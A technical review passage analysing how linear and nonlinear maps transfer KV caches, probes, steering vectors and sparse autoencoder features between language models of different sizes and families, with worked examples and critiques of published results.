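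$$C_K = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \overline{(e \cdot v_i)^2} \,\big/ \sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\tfrac{1}{128}\sum_i \overline{(e \cdot v_i)^2}}$$

The numerator is the error weighted by the queries, and the denominator is the unweighted average. Heo and colleagues don't mention dividing by $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$, but their neutral value of 1 requires it. In the two-dimensional example, the harmful error has a concentration of 2 and the error in the second coordinate has a concentration of 0. The error shared by both keys also has a concentration of 2 but does no harm, so the measure can overstate the damage.

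For values, they weight the squared error at each position by the square of the true attention weight:

$$C_V = \frac{\sum_j a_{tj}^2\, \lVert \hat v_j - v_j \rVert^2 \,\big/ \sum_j a_{tj}^2}{\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_j \lVert \hat v_j - v_j \rVert^2}$$

With the attention weights above, the concentration is about 2 for a value error confined to the first token and about 0.04 for one confined to the second.

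### Lower error can mean worse attention

Least squares also tends to blur attention. The variance of its predictions is R² times the variance of the true vectors, so in a direction where R² is 0.25, the mapped keys spread half as widely as the true ones. A typical score gap of 2 shrinks to 1, and the larger attention weight in the example falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Stretching the predictions back to their full spread would sharpen attention but lower R² from 0.25 to 0.

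*Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that keep this spread. Each map is affine, like a ridge map, but its predictions have the same means and covariances as the target's own keys and values. The researchers then trained a small correction that brings the target's attention weights and outputs closer to normal. On questions about research papers, a ridge map had a lower cache error than their map but distorted the target's attention more.

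Most of their pairs combine models from different families. The table gives results for a map from Ministral 3 14B to Llama 3.1 8B, measured by accuracy on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K and by word overlap with the reference answer on HotpotQA.

| Map | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 87.03 | 4.55 | 6.82 |
| Ridge, corrected | 89.16 | 55.57 | 31.66 |
| Matched spread | 90.19 | 62.77 | 40.71 |
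| Matched spread, corrected | 90.36 | 63.46 | 50.29 |

All four maps are affine, so the ridge map's failure on GSM8K doesn't show that the relation between the two caches is nonlinear. Ridge doesn't always do this badly. When Yun and colleagues rebuilt Heo and colleagues' map for this pair with eight source layers, it scored 53.30 on GSM8K without any correction.

Their correction treats keys and values separately, because the error in a layer's output splits exactly into two parts. With $P$ for the attention weights, $V$ for the values and hats for the mapped versions,

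$$\hat P \hat V W_O - P V W_O = (\hat P - P)\, V W_O + \hat P\, (\hat V - V)\, W_O$$

The first term comes from the keys and the second from the values. We can test them separately by running the target model with mapped keys and its own values, then with its own keys and mapped values, and checking which run loses accuracy.

*CacheLink* (2026) adds a small learned correction to a ridge map between Qwen3 14B and 32B and compares the results with and without it on 350 examples from seven test sets. The correction hardly changed the cache error, but it clearly changed the 32B's attention and next-token probabilities.

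A good fit can still help. Behnam and colleagues trained a map from Llama 3.2 3B to 1B together with a small set of extra weights in the 1B. The pair scored 65.36 for word overlap on questions about stories when they fitted the map to the 1B's own cache before this training, and 23.90 when they skipped that stage.

### Negative R² on new text

The two failing Ministral pairs have a more basic problem than where their errors fall. Heo and colleagues measured R² on HellaSwag tokens for four pairs, using both the linear map and a nonlinear one. Each cell gives the linear result first.

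| Pair | Key R² | Value R² | HellaSwag retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.50 | 97.6 / 97.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | −0.10 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 93.3 / 91.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | −7.81 / −0.19 | 0.17 / 0.44 | 68.0 / 92.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | −3.22 / −0.14 | 0.19 / 0.56 | 58.7 / 95.5 |

A key R² of −7.81 means that the squared error is almost nine times the variance of the keys. But a negative R² alone doesn't predict failure, since the 3B-to-8B map and both nonlinear maps into the 14B have negative values and work.

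A few heads with very low R² could also produce such an average. If 90% of heads had an R² of 0.6 and the rest had −83.5, the average would be −7.81. A researcher should look at the distribution of R² across heads before deciding that a map has failed everywhere.

Value R² does better here. All six maps that keep more than 90% have a value R² of at least 0.44 on HellaSwag text, and both failing maps are below 0.2. The sample is small, but it suggests that the choice of text matters at least as much as the choice between R² and the cosine.

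### What the nonlinear map changed

The nonlinear map uses two small neural networks for each target head, one for the keys and one for the values. Each network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Heo and colleagues trained them on the same calibration data to minimise the same squared error, and tested them only on HellaSwag. Retention there rose by 24 and 37 percentage points on the failing pairs and fell slightly on the other two. It is unknown whether the gains extend to GSM8K.

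The nonlinear map is also much larger than the linear one. With the 20 source layers of the 3B-to-14B pair, it has about 14 billion weights, roughly as many as the target model, compared with 1.7 billion for the linear map.

Heo and colleagues attribute the gain to where the errors occur. On the two failing pairs, the nonlinear map lowered key concentration by 2.31 and 2.71 and raised the attention-output cosine by 0.41 and 0.48. They report only these changes, but concentration can't be negative, so it must have been at least 2.31 under the linear maps, well above the neutral value of 1.

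However, the squared error in the keys also fell, by a factor of about 7 for the 3B-to-14B pair and about 4 for the 8B-to-14B pair. The experiment therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that retention depends on where the errors are and not on their size. The 3B-to-8B pair is also a problem for this conclusion, because the nonlinear map made its key errors both smaller and less concentrated, but retention still fell by 1.5 points.

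The Llama pair's failure in the downward direction remains unexplained. Heo and colleagues report neither a nonlinear map nor error concentrations for it.

### Nonlinearity, extrapolation or training

The evidence that the caches of the failing pairs have a nonlinear relation is mixed. Behnam and colleagues found layers in their target models that no source layer predicts well by a linear map, which offers some support. But in their tests, a nonlinear map alone improved little on a linear one. For Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 1B, a linear map scored 64.38 for word overlap, a plain nonlinear network 64.83, and a combination of the two 66.99. Another nonlinear design, which passes the vectors through a narrower layer, scored 63.37.

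For the failing Ministral pairs, the evidence is mostly against this explanation. Qu and colleagues' narrower map is linear, yet it works on both pairs even without their correction. Yun and colleagues used Heo and colleagues' ridge map design to map Qwen3 4B, from another family, to Ministral 3 14B. The 14B scored 63.41 on MMLU with the mapped cache, compared with 75.63 with its own. In Heo and colleagues' study, it scored at chance with caches mapped from smaller Ministral models. The two studies used different post-trained versions of the 14B, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but Yun and colleagues' result shows that linear maps into this architecture can work.

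Poor extrapolation is the more likely explanation. With a small penalty, a closed-form fit can rely on source directions that hardly vary in the calibration text, and then go wrong on text where they vary more. The nonlinear network probably relies little on such directions because it was trained for only about 625 steps (20 passes over about 128,000 rows in batches of 4,096). Training a linear map for the same number of steps would show whether the network's gain comes from its nonlinearity or from the short training.

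Results from other pairs also suggest that the calibration text affects how well a map works. Yun and colleagues fitted their map from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 4B on three sets of text and tested it on QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles that they didn't use for fitting. Accuracy was 47.70 after fitting on reasoning problems alone, 60.98 after fitting on HotpotQA prompts alone, and 63.57 after fitting on an equal mixture of the two. A ridge map from Qwen3 4B to 14B, fitted on the mixture, kept 96% of the 14B's GSM8K accuracy. Qu and colleagues' refit from the 8B, which should be a better source, kept only 9.7% after fitting on web pages. The prompts and scoring also differed, so the calibration text may explain only part of that gap.

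Differences in training could be the underlying cause, but nobody has tested this. Heo and colleagues leave training data and fine-tuning recipes to future work. They note that their Ministral models are tuned for reasoning and have a perplexity on Wikipedia text orders of magnitude above the other families'. Web pages may therefore put these models in an unusual state, which would make such pages poor calibration text. This can't fully explain the failures, because the 3B-to-8B map works despite the same problem. A difference in recipes alone also can't explain why the Llama map works upward but fails downward, because both directions involve the same two models.

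Heo and colleagues don't report calibration R² for the two failing pairs. A high R² would support extrapolation as the cause of the failures, while a low R² would mean that the maps never fitted well.

### Diagnosing a failed map

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low R² on the calibration text | Misaligned tokens, too few source layers, or content the source lacks | Compare the token sequences, then add source layers |
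| High R² on the calibration text, low or negative on new text | Overfitting or unsuitable calibration text | Refit on text closer to the task and try larger penalties |
| Strongly negative key R² with good accuracy | A few bad heads, or errors that shift all scores equally | Compute R² for each head and compare attention weights |
| Good R² on new text, low attention-output cosine | Key errors along the queries, blurred attention, or value errors on heavily attended tokens | Run the target with only the keys mapped, then only the values |
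| High cosine, poor accuracy | Damage in a few important heads or layers, hidden by the average | Put the true cache back one layer at a time |
| Good multiple-choice scores, poor GSM8K | Loss of details from the prompt, or errors that build up in generation | Compare next-token probabilities at each step of a fixed solution |
| A nonlinear map works where a linear one fails | A nonlinear relation, or a closed-form fit that extrapolates badly | Train a linear map with the same optimiser and number of steps |
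| The map works in one direction only | The two directions are separate fits, and one model may hold content the other lacks | Measure R² on new text and the cosine for each direction |

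## Carrying probes and steering vectors across model sizes

A fitted map can also carry a single direction from one model to another. If a probe for French found in the source still detects French in the target after mapping, or if a mapped steering vector still makes the target write in French, that would suggest the two models encode French in corresponding ways. This is a weaker test than running the target on a whole mapped cache, because only one direction comes from the source.

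Nearly all the published work on this maps hidden states, not heads, and every experimental result in this section is about hidden states.

### Two rules for two kinds of direction

Let the forward map be $h^T \approx h^S W + b$, with hidden states written as rows. The reverse map, $h^S \approx h^T V + c$, comes from a second regression with the two models swapped.

A steering vector $s$ is a displacement: it moves the source's state from $h^S$ to $h^S + s$. The mapped state then moves by

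$$(h^S + s)W + b - (h^S W + b) = sW$$

so a steering vector goes through the forward matrix, and the offset drops out.

A probe $w$ turns a state into a score, $h^S w^\top$. To use it on the target, one can map the target's state back to the source and apply the probe there:

$$h^S w^\top \approx (h^T V + c)\,w^\top = h^T (wV^\top)^\top + c\,w^\top$$

The probe in the target is therefore $wV^\top$, which uses the transpose of the reverse matrix. The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect how the texts rank. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses both rules.

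The two rules can give very different directions. Suppose the target stores the same two features as the source, but its first coordinate is ten times as large. A steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), which moves both features by the right amount. A probe of (1, 1), which adds the two features, has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same score. The steering rule would turn this probe into (10, 1), which gives the first feature 100 times the weight of the second. The rules agree only if the map is a rotation or reflection, because only then is the reverse matrix the transpose of the forward one.

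### The reverse map is not the inverse

The four-token example from the fitting section shows why the reverse map needs its own regression. The source has two coordinates, the target has one, and the forward weights are (2, 1). The squared targets add up to 11 and their products with the two source coordinates add up to 4 and 2, so the reverse weights are

$$V = \left(\tfrac{4}{11},\ \tfrac{2}{11}\right)$$

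Going from the target to the source and back multiplies a target value by

$$\tfrac{4}{11}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{11}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.909$$

which equals the R² of the forward map. With a single target coordinate this always holds, so the round trip is exact only if the fit is perfect. The other round trip loses more. A source displacement of (1, −2) maps to 2 − 2 = 0 in the target, and nothing can bring it back.

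The probe rule has a useful property under ordinary least squares. If we regress the source probe's scores directly on the target's states, the solution is

$$(Y^\top Y)^{-1} Y^\top (X w^\top) = V w^\top$$

which is the carried probe. For example, a source probe that reads the first coordinate gives the four tokens scores of 1, −1, 0 and 0, and regressing these on the target gives 4/11, the first entry of $V$. A carried probe is thus the best linear prediction of one number per text, and it can work well even if the map predicts most of the source's state badly. A steering vector needs the forward map to get a displacement right in thousands of coordinates. This alone could make probes easier to transfer.

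### Including the offset in a steering vector

Bello and colleagues include the offset when they map a steering vector, giving $sW + b$ in the notation used here. This adds the same vector, $b$, to every concept's direction. Suppose a steering vector maps to (3, 0) without the offset, and the offset is (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1, as they do before steering, gives (0.6, 0.8). The component along the concept's direction is then 0.6 instead of 1, and the 0.8 component comes from the offset, which has nothing to do with the concept.

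The result also depends on the length of the source vector. Doubling the source vector changes the sum to (6, 4), which points in a different direction, although both source vectors represent the same concept. If the code follows the formula, the mapped vectors in the experiments were less accurate than the map allowed. The loss of accuracy depends on how long the offset is compared with $sW$.

### Fitting the map on the concept's own texts

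In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closest to the method used for heads. They used closed-form ordinary least squares, without an offset, to fit maps between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then carried steering vectors for eleven concepts, such as refusal, happiness and harmfulness, between every pair of models.

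They first fitted a separate map for each concept, on the same contrasting texts that defined its steering vector. The steered models gave harmful answers to 88–98% of test prompts, compared with 0–4% without steering. The mapped vectors worked about as well as the target model's own.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because least squares nearly guarantees the result. These models' hidden states have 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. If a concept has fewer texts than that, which is likely, the map can reproduce the target's state for every text exactly. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector is the difference between the average states of two groups of texts, so an exact map would also reproduce the target's steering vector, even if the two models had nothing in common.

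The scores fit this explanation. On one measure of self-preservation, Llama 2 scored 60.00% with its own vector, 59.95% with Qwen2's and 59.97% with Llama 3.1's.

A second experiment avoids the problem by fitting the map on texts about a different concept. Steering still worked in most cases, but less well. The share of harmful answers fell from 94% to 51% on average over the six ordered pairs, with a range of 32% to 94%. So part of the relation between the models carries over from one concept to another.

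Huang and colleagues count 4 failures in 216 cases (2%) for the first experiment and 17 in 216 (8%) for the second. But their tables contain only 108 cross-model results for each experiment, and 10 (9%) in the first and 22 (20%) in the second are worse than the unsteered model. Many of these failures are small differences on a ten-point scale with 50 test questions, so some could be noise.

They also tried a random matrix in place of the fitted one, and the models then chose between two answers almost at random. A random vector of the same length as the mapped one would have been a fairer control. The matrix sizes they report suggest that the random entries were typically about 1, which would make a steering vector about 60 times longer. A vector that long probably disrupts a model whatever its direction.

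In one of their results, steering Qwen2 0.5B with its own harmfulness vector made at most 54% of its answers harmful. The same vector, mapped to Qwen2 7B, made 86% or 88% of the larger model's answers harmful (the paper gives both figures), and the 7B's own vector gave 88%. But they also fitted this map on the harmfulness texts, so it may have just reproduced the 7B's own vector. The result therefore doesn't establish that the 0.5B's vector is better than its effect on the 0.5B suggests.

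### Steering Gemma 2 9B with directions from the 2B

Bello and colleagues used gradient descent to train maps from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. They trained the maps on general text, which makes a successful transfer more informative. They aimed to match layers by relative depth, but their list of training runs gives layer 20 for both models. That is about three quarters of the way through the 2B's 26 layers, but just under halfway through the 9B's 42.

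In one test, they carried over a direction that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. They computed it from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts, and GPT-4.1 rated 15 responses at each steering strength. The mapped direction had about the same effect as the 9B model's own direction. With 15 responses, an average rating near one half has a standard error of about 0.13, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

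Another test used 13 sets of two-choice questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it believes humans are watching it. For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer over the other, once with its own steering vector and once with the mapped one. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the attitude.

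These correlations are hard to interpret because they compare the same model on the same questions. Even without steering, the 9B favors some answers more strongly than others, and that variation appears in both sets. At a steering strength of zero the correlation would be 1, and at low strengths a mapped vector that did nothing could still produce a high correlation. Correlating the changes from the unsteered model, or including a random direction as a baseline, would be more informative.

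They also tried to avoid the information loss in the source's hidden state. A sparse autoencoder gives each of its features an activation strength, and they trained a second map from these strengths to the 9B's hidden state. For three features (writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and speaking French), this map steered the 9B better than the map from hidden states. They had predicted this because a hidden state may not preserve every feature's strength. But the second map also has several times as many inputs, which could equally explain the gain.

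Bello and colleagues note that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues reported mixed or negative results for affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear network instead.

### Which languages transfer

Chen and colleagues also steered Gemma 2, and their results are detailed enough to show where the transfer fails. They mapped between layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 33 of the 9B model, which are at about the same relative depth. They trained the forward and reverse maps together on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and penalized round trips through both maps that failed to return the original state.

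The steering vectors switch the language of a model's answers. Each vector is the difference between the model's average state on text in some language and its average state on English text. Steering sets the state's component along the vector to its usual value for that language. This value was measured again in the target model, so only the vector's direction came from the source model.

The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language, over 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. Without steering, the percentage was at most 1%.

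| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Danish | 42 | 25 | 65 | 14 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The German direction transfers almost perfectly both ways between the models, but the Czech direction hardly transfers at all. Each model has its own Czech direction that works, so both represent the concept, but the least-squares fit doesn't map one to the other.

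The fitting text is a likely reason. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, and a map can't be fitted to match two models' Czech directions using text that contains almost no Czech. Bonás and colleagues had a related problem, because much of their direction for unsafe tool calls lay outside the part of the source that they kept. Anyone transferring a concept should therefore check how much the source's states vary along the concept's direction in the calibration text.

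The 9B's results with its own vectors look faulty for ten of the 20 languages. In alphabetical order of language code, the ten from Finnish to Romanian all score 17% or less, and the other ten all score 24% or more. The 2B shows no such pattern. A problem in one batch of runs would explain the 9B's pattern better than anything about the languages. French and Italian, where the mapped vectors seem to do far better than the 9B's own, are both in the low-scoring block. On the ten languages outside it, the 9B averages 58% with its own vectors and 20% with vectors mapped from the 2B, so the mapped vectors keep about a third of the effect.

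For probes, Chen and colleagues used the much smaller Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. They trained probes on the 70M model and applied them to the 160M model's states after mapping those states into the 70M model's space. On average over eight classification datasets, the carried probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the 160M model. These results can't be compared with the steering results, which come from a different pair of models.

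### Do probes transfer better than steering vectors?

Sadeghi and Becker tested both kinds of direction on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. These models belong to different families, so this isn't a test of two sizes of one model. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts and carried directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment between all six ordered pairs of models.

They used different directions for probing and steering, because the best probe is generally not the best steering vector. Suppose texts with and without a concept differ by (1, 1) on average, but within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The average difference is the natural direction to steer along, but it is a poor probe because the first coordinate adds so much noise. Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives (0.11, 1), which relies mostly on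 the second coordinate. If the data are normally distributed, this probe scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it 77% of the time, compared with 67% for (1, 1).

That percentage is the AUROC, a standard measure of probes for which 50% is chance. Sadeghi and Becker scored a carried probe by how much of the target's own margin over chance it keeps:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC of the carried probe} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC of the target's own probe} - 0.5}$$

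They scored each carried steering vector by dividing its effect on the target's answers by the effect of the target's own vector. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each vector until both changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They also tried carrying each kind of direction with the wrong rule. The table gives the range over the six pairs, as a percentage of what the target's own direction achieves.

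| Direction and rule | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, probe rule | 81 to 91 | 86 to 91 |
| Probe, steering rule | 10 to 87 | −10 to 86 |
| Steering vector, steering rule | 44 to 69 | 65 to 93 |
| Steering vector, probe rule | −13 to 61 | 5 to 85 |

The choice of rule matters most when Gemma is involved. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule keep between −10% and 17%, where a negative value means worse than chance. Gemma's states vary greatly along directions that have little to do with the two concepts, and a probe carried by the wrong rule picks up that variation, like the probe that gave one feature 100 times too much weight.

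Under the right rules, steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of pair and concept. But Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count a share of at least 80% as strong and a share below 50% as weak. Most steering results fell in between, and 9 of the 12 combinations were inconclusive by these criteria.

The gap between the two roles may also be smaller than it looks in the table, because AUROC near its maximum changes little as the separation between the two groups of texts changes. The target's own probes score 96% to 98%. A carried probe could lose a third of the separation and still keep about 85% of the margin over chance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation directly, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it, and they kept more than the steering vectors did in 9 of the 12 combinations. Those combinations come from only three models and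 overlap heavily, so they aren't independent.

Some of the loss in steering could come from the maps, whose R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on new neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The tendency for probes to carry over better than steering vectors was clearer for a third concept, whether a model can answer a factual question. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of the margin, while steering vectors kept 30% to 79% of their effect.

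Surprisingly, directions carried by such poor maps still work, probably because a direction only has to point roughly the right way. In the two sentiment transfers into Gemma, the carried steering vector was almost perpendicular to Gemma's own, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02, but it had 72% and 70% of the effect. Gemma's own vector seems to lie mostly along directions that don't affect sentiment. Successful steering therefore shows only that the carried direction has enough of the part that affects the output, not that the two models use the same direction.

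### Why replacing a state is a harder test

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and Xin, whose mapped hidden states fitted Pythia 410M closely but reduced its correct answers on reasoning questions from 8.8% to below 1%. The difference is in what the target has to do with the mapped vector. Steering changes the target's state to

$$h^T + \alpha\, sW$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. Replacement changes it to

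$$h^S W + b = h^T - e$$

where $e$ is the map's error for that token. Steering keeps everything in the target's state that the map can't predict, and replacement deletes it.

Replacing a state with a mapped one also disturbs the model more than adding a carried steering vector. In the Pythia study, the mapped and true states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, and two vectors of equal length with that similarity are about 24% of their length apart. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors in Llama and Qwen at around a tenth of the state's length, so even a carried vector that points in a completely wrong direction disturbs the state less than a replacement with a cosine similarity of 0.97. An experimenter can also adjust the strength of a steering vector, while a replacement error is different for every token and can't be removed by tuning.

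Chen and colleagues used the same maps for both tests. They ran one model on text up to the mapped layer, converted its state and ran the rest of the other model from there. The table shows the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small model starts, large finishes | Large model starts, small finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
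| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

A steering vector can transfer well between two models even when a combination of the two predicts poorly. For Gemma, the combination that starts in the 2B and finishes in the 9B has a loss 39% higher than the 9B alone, and it predicts worse than the 2B alone. But in the language experiment, a German vector mapped from the same layer of the 2B to the same layer of the 9B worked almost as well as the 9B's own.

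A mapped state can work poorly as a replacement and still contain the relevant information. When Chen and colleagues mapped the small model's state to the large one and back, the small model's loss rose by less than 1% in all three pairs. The mapped state still contained the information the small model uses, but not in a form that the large model could use fully. Their penalty on failed round trips encouraged this, because a map can lower the penalty by keeping information anywhere in the target's state, whether or not the target uses it there.

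The Pythia result doesn't rule out shared directions between the 160M and the 410M, because Zhang and Xin tested whole states rather than single concepts, and the 410M failed most of the questions even with its own states. A successful replacement is stronger evidence than successful steering. Qwen3 32B passed this harder test when it worked from a cache mapped from the 14B, although those maps predict keys and values, not hidden states.

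### The same rules for keys and values

Both rules hold for any affine map, including maps between heads, but steering vectors need care with the pooled maps of Heo and colleagues. In the 14B-to-32B map, each target head has 8,192 inputs from 64 source heads, many with overlapping content. Suppose two source coordinates are copies of each other and the target equals both. Ridge gives each a weight of about 0.5. Moving only one of them by 1 moves the target by 0.5, half the correct amount, because the two always move together in the source. A steering vector should therefore be the average difference over all 8,192 inputs, not just those from the head where a researcher found the concept.

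For values, steering a head turns out to be a special case of steering the hidden state. If we add the same vector $u$ to every value in a head, the attention weights still add up to one, so

$$\sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}(v_j + u) = o_t + u$$

and the head adds an extra $uW_O$ to the hidden state at every token. In Qwen3 32B, eight query heads share each value, so the total is $u$ times the sum of their eight output matrices. If we change only the values of the prompt, the effect shrinks in proportion to the attention that later tokens pay to the prompt.

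Keys behave differently. Adding $u$ to every key before the RoPE rotation changes the score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $j$ by

$$q_t R_{t-j}\, u^\top$$

apart from the constant divisor. This depends on the query and on the distance between the two tokens, but not on the content of token $j$. A constant vector can make a head look nearer or further back, but it can't make the head attend more to French words, for example. To do that, a researcher would have to change only the keys of the French words.

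Carrying a probe from the 14B to the 32B requires a reverse map, which predicts the 14B's keys or values from the 32B's. A probe on one 14B head then becomes a probe on all the 32B heads that the map uses as inputs. The new probe can show that the concept is readable from those heads together, but not which of them holds it.

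## What the maps show about shared features

A map that fits well, a mapped cache that the target model can use, and a steering vector that works in both models are all evidence that two sizes of a model share something, but they support claims of different strength. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Predictability: a matrix predicts the target's activations from the source's | R² on new text, beyond what the tokens alone explain |
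| Usability: the target can work with the prediction | The target's output when mapped activations replace its own |
| Matching features: single features in one model correspond to single features in the other | Features found separately in each model that are active on the same tokens and have the same effect on the output |
| Shared mechanism: both models compute a feature in the same way | The parts that compute it in each model, and interventions showing that they use the same inputs and do the same job |

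The least squares fit tests how well the keys and values of Qwen3 14B predict those of Qwen3 32B. Running the 32B model on the mapped keys and values tests whether it can use them. Neither test can show that individual features match or that the two models compute them in the same way.

### Good predictions don't pair up features

Suppose the source's activation is a sum of feature directions, $h^S = f D_S$. The row vector $f$ holds the strength of each feature, and each row of $D_S$ is one feature's direction. Suppose also that the target holds the same information but divides it into different features, with strengths $fQ$ for some invertible matrix $Q$, so that $h^T = f Q D_T$. If $D_S$ is invertible, the matrix

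$$W = D_S^{-1} Q D_T$$

gives $h^S W = h^T$ exactly. This works for every invertible $Q$, so R² is 1 whether the target has the source's features or a thorough mixture of them.

For example, suppose the source has one feature for French text and one for legal text, with strengths $a$ and $b$, and the target has features with strengths $a + b$ and $a - b$. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and have the same variance, each target feature has a correlation of 0.71 with French and of 0.71 or −0.71 with legal text. No pairing of source and target features is better than any other, yet the map predicts the target's activation exactly. The map therefore also passes a replacement test.

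Pairing up features takes an extra assumption, such as the one behind sparse autoencoders, that real features are rarely active. If 10% of tokens are French and 10% are legal, independently of each other, then $a + b$ is active on 19% of tokens. An autoencoder trained on the target would therefore tend to find the French and legal features separately. That still wouldn't show that the target's later layers use them separately. To find out, a researcher would have to change one direction at a time and measure the effect on the output.

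Matching features can come from different computations. One model might detect French by its short common words and another by its accents. If the resulting feature is equally strong in both models throughout the test text, neither a regression nor a replacement test at that layer can distinguish the two methods.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder between sizes

Chen and colleagues tested features more directly by moving whole autoencoders between models. Their experiments concern hidden states, not heads. An autoencoder computes feature strengths with an encoder matrix $E$ and rebuilds the hidden state with a decoder matrix $D$:

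$$f = \phi(hE + b_E), \qquad \hat h = fD + b_D$$

where $\phi$ sets most strengths to zero. Each column of $E$ works like a probe, and each row of $D$ is a direction one could steer along. The two transfer rules therefore apply. With the forward map $h^S W + b$ and the reverse map $h^T V + c$, the transferred autoencoder is

$$E' = VE, \quad b_E' = cE + b_E, \quad D' = DW, \quad b_D' = b_D W + b$$

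This is the same as mapping the target's state down to the source, running the source's autoencoder and mapping the result back up.

The transferred autoencoder does much worse than one trained on the target model. For Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the unexplained share of variance seems to double, from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the 2B's hidden state has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B's has 3,584, so the transferred features can't describe variation in at least 1,280 of the 9B's dimensions. The conference version of the study, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), calls the representation spaces of small and large models "highly similar", which is too strong given this result.

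The transferred autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues transferred an autoencoder from Pythia 70M to 160M and trained it further. It reached about 90% of variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than an autoencoder that started from random directions. That figure includes the computation for fitting the map, but not for training the 70M autoencoder or running the models to collect activations. For small autoencoders, fitting the map can take more computation than it saves.

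During this training, the transferred directions turned less than random starting directions did, which suggests that many were already close to useful ones. But the transferred directions also start in the part of the space that the target uses. To separate the two effects, one could mix the source's directions at random before mapping them. This would keep them in the same part of the space but destroy the individual features. If the mixed version saved as much computation, the saving would be weak evidence that the two models' features match.

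Chen and colleagues also used between 1 and 50 transferred features at a time to classify texts from eight datasets. Classifiers refitted on the transferred features did almost as well as those using features from the 160M model's own autoencoder. Even without refitting, classifiers using the transferred features beat those using random features on most datasets.

A transferred encoder calculates a source feature from the target's state, so its success shows that the target's state contains that feature's strength in linear form. The target might still divide the same information into different features, so these results don't show that the features match. A second autoencoder, trained on the target from scratch, would provide stronger evidence if it had a single feature that behaved like the transferred one.

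### Which features transfer well

Chen and colleagues compared structural and semantic features by having a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active in every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and a feature for food would be semantic.

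Chen and colleagues then transferred the features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. For each token, they multiplied the feature's strength by its direct effect on the score of the next token, and they correlated these products between the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features varied more, with many transferring very well and many very badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, while the structural part of the representation stays similar.

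Frequency could also explain the result. A feature that is active in every version of a sentence is probably common in ordinary text, while a feature for a narrow subject may rarely appear in the text used to fit the map. In the same study, steering vectors for languages that were rare in the fitting text also transferred worse. Comparing structural and semantic features that are equally common would help separate the two explanations.

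Chen and colleagues also checked three features with known functions:

- Two entropy features have large directions that lie mostly where they barely affect the relative scores of the next tokens. Both kept this property after transfer.
- One attention-deactivation feature makes a later head attend more to the first token, which effectively switches that head off. After transfer, Chen and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 medium on which it had the same effect.

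The attention result is the weaker of the two. GPT-2 medium has more than 200 heads after the mapped layer, so a search through them could find a suitable one by chance. The transferred feature also had the opposite effect on another head. Three features from one pair of models are too few to establish how often features keep their function after transfer.

### Comparing two autoencoders row by row

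Bello and colleagues tried to compare features from two separately trained autoencoders, one each for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, and its decoder matrix holds one direction per feature. They used least squares to predict the 2B's decoder matrix from the 9B's. The error (the square root of the summed squares) was about 114, much smaller than for random matrices of the same shape. They took this as strong evidence that the two sets of features are close to linearly related.

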